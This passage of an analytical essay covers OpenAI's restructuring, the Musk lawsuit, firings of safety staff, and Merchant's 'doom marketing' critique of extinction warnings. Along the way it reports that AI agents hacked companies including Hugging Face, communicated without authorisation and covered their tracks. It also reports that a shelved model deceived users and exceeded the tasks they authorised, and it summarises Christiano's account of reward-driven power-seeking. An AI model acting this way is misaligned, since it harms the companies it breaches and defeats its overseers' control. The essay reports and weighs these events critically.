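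The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. *OpenAI* (Wiblin, 2025), a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the main safeguards. The nonprofit's mission legally overrides profit in safety and security decisions, and a Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from deploying a model the committee considers unsafe. The Foundation also controls who sits on the company's board. It holds this power through a special "Class N" share and would keep it even if it sold its entire 26% stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026).

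In return, the regulators let OpenAI abolish its profit caps, as Lovely recorded in *Reporting on OpenAI's restructuring*. The Foundation now gets roughly a quarter of the company's value instead of everything above the caps. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the Foundation may well get more than it would have under the old rules, because investors could have taken most of the returns before reaching their caps. If OpenAI builds AGI and earns the fortune its founders expected, which is the case OpenAI created the caps for, the Foundation has given up most of that fortune.

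Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, called the restructuring the largest transfer ever made out of a charity. He also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, who replied that the "greedy corporate structure" critics were complaining about was the same one that Patagonia and Anthropic use, and that the nonprofit's share was worth almost as much as all of Anthropic. McLaughlin's comparison is right about the legal form, but Patagonia did not begin as a charity with a claim on its own future profits.

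OpenAI's leaders said the change would make the Foundation "one of the most well-resourced philanthropic organizations in the world", and on paper it did. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that a tax filing put the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and gave away about $41 million that year. The grants look tiny relative to the assets, but the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months and could not spend shares like cash.

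The change in legal form also affects who can enforce the mission. A state attorney general can sue a charity that strays from its purpose. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue to enforce the stated public purpose, and they have the most to gain if the company neglects it. Keeping the Foundation in charge preserves a role for the attorneys general, which is why the Foundation's independence became the critics' main concern.

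### Musk v. Altman

Musk had meanwhile filed his own suit in August 2024. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, fast-tracked some of his claims because she saw a public interest in resolving them quickly, according to Local News Matters (2026). Musk said that he and Altman had agreed to found a nonprofit that would develop AGI for humanity's benefit and share its technology openly. His main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had misused the $38 million he gave it for a charitable purpose. He now wanted $150 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's full return to nonprofit status, Fortune (2026) reported.

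The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk's side said Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes" from a founder who had left before ChatGPT succeeded, Semafor reported. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims and had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, saying there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, PBS reported.

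The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, as Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI won without a ruling that its conversion was proper.

Merchant had called it "somewhat ironic" that Musk was among the few people to object to OpenAI's change of character. His report explains the irony by citing OpenAI's account that, when its leaders first discussed raising for-profit money in 2017, Musk proposed either folding the laboratory into Tesla or taking a majority stake and becoming chief executive himself. That history weakens Musk's claim to have been an innocent donor and supports Merchant's argument that both sides of the later lawsuit had commercial ambitions early on. In the trial's second week, Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) described both sides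 as surrendering the "moral high ground".

### The settlement's first year

The verdict removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Within days, news broke that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its record on user safety, data practices and child protection, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

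Critics of the restructuring graded its first year in the *OpenAI Report Card* and found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who are supposed to overrule the company for the sake of the mission also run it for investors. The settlement required one more director who served only the Foundation, and OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. Two finance executives had joined both boards in July.

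The *Report Card* also lists conflicts of interest revealed in the Musk trial. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. The 2019 rule against conflicted votes covered stakes in OpenAI itself, but a director can also profit from a stake in a supplier. These holdings don't show that OpenAI overpaid anyone.

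The critics are harsher about safety, and a little careless. They complain that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams "since then". But their own fuller account spreads the four closures over roughly two years, starting with the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded well before the settlement. The change to the mission statement fits Merchant's history of OpenAI's language, in which "safe" gradually gave way to "AGI". It fits less well with the idea that talking about safety is good for business, since a company that profits from the word has a reason to keep it.

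None of this tests whether the Foundation would use its powers against the company's interests. The 2023 board also had clear legal authority, and lost because staff and Microsoft could leave it with a company that had no employees. The Safety and Security Committee's power to delay a model may be easier to use, since employees are less likely to walk out over one delay than over the loss of their chief executive. But the committee's members would still have to defy colleagues on a largely shared board, and after a stock market listing they would also face public shareholders.

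Bonta, who had negotiated the settlement, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after its experimental AI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the business it controls as defendants, and alleges a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

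## Merchant on OpenAI and the extinction debate (autumn 2026)

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into several companies, communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). After the most serious hack, on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. The hack was also one reason Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, but Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. People who rarely talked about AI began asking Merchant whether it would kill everyone.

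### "AI will not exterminate the human race"

In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, published on 12 September, Merchant (2026) wrote that AI would not kill us all. He was far more worried about the AI companies. He said they were building systems for mass surveillance and for replacing workers, had given the government "autonomously generated kill lists", and had allowed their AI to commit felony hacks. In his view, AI had done these things because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it to, not because it had an all-powerful mind of its own.

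He had drawn a similar contrast about jobs eight days earlier. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been forecasting a jobs apocalypse for three years. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) replied that AI was mostly making workers miserable instead of replacing tens of millions of them.

Merchant had been sceptical about extinction in his 2023 interview with Hendrix, and he now denied the risk outright, though he accepted that the fear was widespread inside the companies. He pointed out that safety researchers still working at Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly agreed with Coxon, and that many engineers put the chance of an AI apocalypse at 10–25%. He also conceded more about the technology than he once had, calling it "sophisticated" and potentially disruptive, especially in cybersecurity.

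The hacks are an awkward example for Merchant because agents that communicate without authorisation and hide what they have done are not simply following directions, even though OpenAI built and trained them. Three days before Merchant's post, Paul Christiano (2026) offered an explanation in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that developers train agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He thought recent incidents suggested that the problem was no longer just theoretical.

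Merchant describes existential risk as the possibility that AI will become "sentient or semi-sentient" and exterminate humanity. Christiano's argument doesn't require sentience. It is also compatible with Merchant's view that people are responsible, since people chose the training method. A company can be to blame for a system it cannot control, so blaming the company does not show that the system is safe.

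Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that "most people could die" if it happened. He called these figures subjective. They are a reason to doubt Merchant's flat denial, though they also mean Christiano thinks such a loss of control probably won't happen within three years.

Merchant's politics do not depend on denying the risk of extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* leaves the extinction question open and still asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future.

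### Who gains from the warnings

Merchant repeated his 2023 argument under the name "doom marketing", but described a wider audience for the marketing. His first column was mainly about corporate customers, whereas this time he listed "investors, partners, consumers, and the state".

Although he rejects the prediction of extinction, he also now suggests that it may "help fuel the movement against" what the technology companies are doing. He attributes the spread of Coxon's warning partly to how much the public had learned about AI companies since 2023, when it was easier to dismiss their executives as "eccentric geeks". The companies had since become far richer, and people had seen how they behaved, how AI was already affecting them and how many data centres it needed. There were also constant headlines about rogue models. His view has changed substantially since 2023, when he counted even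 Musk's demand for a pause as part of the publicity loop, because a warning that recruits opponents also harms the companies it publicises.

On 13 September, Merchant (2026) published *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, a conversation with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor about their book *End Times Fascism*. In the introduction, he asked why companies that see "even an outside chance" of their technology killing everyone are still building it. The question takes the companies' claims as its premise, as did his 2023 question about why OpenAI had to be a for-profit corporation. He said he and his guests had discussed how some of the world's most influential men gained power by "forecasting and manipulating end times visions".

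David Krueger, an AI researcher, gave one answer in testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said the chief executives are "desperate" and see that they are a few years from building something that scares them. He said they want someone to defuse the race but generally don't believe that is possible. A chief executive who thinks this has reason both to warn the public and to carry on. That belief is also convenient for anyone who owns a large stake in the company.

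Krueger called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns are decades old. Their age shows that the companies didn't invent the fear to sell chatbots, but Merchant doesn't claim they did. He says they profit from it, and Krueger acknowledged that executives may sometimes exaggerate the risk to hype their products.

By 24 September Merchant thought the extinction story was winning out over Donald Trump's story of AI as a vehicle for American dominance. Two days earlier Trump had told the United Nations that the United States would rename AI "super intelligence" and reject any global scheme to control it. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, noted that "artificial intelligence" was itself branding, which the computer scientist John McCarthy said he had invented to get money for a summer study in 1956. Merchant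 thought Trump's story was "dying on the vine" after weeks of talk about extinction, "fanned by the leaders in the AI companies themselves". In his subtitle he wrote that the outcome left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

He seems to mean that if a dangerous superintelligence is coming and somebody has to make it safe, money will go to the companies already building it. That is plausible for investors, but governments reacted differently that autumn. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that within about a week of the post, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into safety practices at both companies. The hacks probably did more to attract investigators than anything an executive had said. Still, these events fit Merchant's post of 12 September, in which fear strengthens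 the opposition, better than his prediction of maximal profit.

Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, suggested that the companies also benefit when the public discusses chief executives' opinions and character instead of regulation. Other critics stayed closer to Merchant's original argument. In October, Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour observed that years of such warnings have not hurt business. But a company can prosper despite its warnings, so this does not prove that the warnings help.

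Anthropic had provided more direct evidence in July, with a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. Landymore (2026) covered it under the title *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Merchant had no example this good in 2023, when he was inferring a sales strategy from interviews and research papers. The commercial shows that one AI company, though not OpenAI, thought a hint of danger would improve its image, but it doesn't show that sales rose as a result.

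### Three dismissals

Around the end of September, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", NPR reported, while they said the company had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

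Much of the dispute concerns METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the hack. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

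Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and the July open letter had adopted it.

OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company could have good reason to keep such information secret even from a friendly evaluator.

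The law probably would not favour the employees. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties. He added that this did not make the firings right. Without the records, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or used one as a pretext.

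If the employees are right, the dismissals support Merchant's broader view that OpenAI sets safety aside when it threatens the company's control. They are harder to reconcile with the simplest form of the fear-as-marketing argument, because if alarm sells AI, OpenAI had little reason to silence people who raise it. Merchant could answer that vague warnings about immense future power help sell AI, while detailed evidence of a company's present failures only embarrasses it.

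OpenAI's handling of another incident fits that narrower version. Its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months but hadn't disclosed it when independent researchers revealed it. But companies in every industry hide embarrassing failures, even those that never advertise danger, so OpenAI could have stayed silent simply to avoid embarrassment.

### A shelved model and a new director

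That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

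This conduct ought to count against Merchant's argument, since OpenAI delayed revenue from a flagship product while preparing to sell shares to the public. He could compare it to the GPT-2 episode of 2019, but by 2026 OpenAI had paying customers and strong competitors, so it had much more to lose by holding a model back.

He would do better to argue that releasing the model would have been bad business. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and after the Hugging Face hack it could have exposed OpenAI to more lawsuits and investigations. The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, though it said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The decision shows that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI. It is less clear that they would stop one if the flaw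 were dangerous in the long run but invisible to customers.

Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit board is weaker evidence of restraint, because OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general required it to add a director, but the choice of Christiano is more informative. In a statement on 9 September, he wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He expected that AI systems might take over AI research within several months to several years. He wrote that six months of fully automated research could then bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed this would produce superintelligence, and that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of it.

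Christiano joined the board because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and he now sits on its Safety and Security Committee. He said developers should slow down where necessary and share evidence about the risks. Merchant could say that a respected critic on the board gives OpenAI the same "halo of respectability" he described in 2023. Christiano tried to limit that use of his name by writing that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices. The directors who fired Altman in 2023 also believed in their mission and lost the dispute, so the appointment would be much stronger evidence against Merchant if the committee blocked a profitable model over management's objections.

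### Can the argument be tested?

Merchant could explain the dismissals as OpenAI suppressing bad news, and the shelved model and Christiano's appointment as OpenAI trying to improve its reputation. Each explanation is reasonable, but if warnings, silence and restraint all count as good for business, almost nothing OpenAI did could prove him wrong.

The claim that warnings sell AI is the easiest part to test, because it concerns buyers. Researchers could ask the managers who sign corporate contracts what persuaded them, or compare a company's sales and fundraising after a prominent warning with those after a product launch. It would count against the claim if companies that issued prominent warnings did no better than similar companies that didn't.

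Testing motive requires internal documents, and one came out in Musk's lawsuit. The programmer Simon Willison quoted it on his weblog. In October 2022 Altman told the board that he wanted OpenAI to release a model comparable to GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware, before its rival Stability or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage competing releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Commercial strategy clearly influenced what Altman wanted to share, but he was proposing to give a model away, and he doesn't mention danger in the quoted passage. An email proposing a public warning because it would help raise money would be far better evidence for Merchant's view.

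"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in a post that Merchant reproduced below the Klein and Taylor conversation. He said many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If their messages confirmed this, it would be hard to argue that they exaggerate the danger to sell AI. Merchant could still say that the warnings help sales, whatever the executives intend.

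Altman has had reason to see that fear can do harm. In a blog post after a week of violence, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that he and other AI chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms, and that he used some of that language in the same post.

OpenAI's conduct would be most informative where restraint loses the company money and brings little public credit, for instance if it held back a working model while a rival sold an equivalent one. Christiano's standard of "externally verifiable behavior and results" is also useful here, because nobody has to guess what executives feel. On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. METR and Redwood had been allowed only six days to examine the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse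 to end its relationship with METR. If OpenAI instead gave METR lasting access and let it publish findings that drove customers away, Merchant would struggle to call that marketing.
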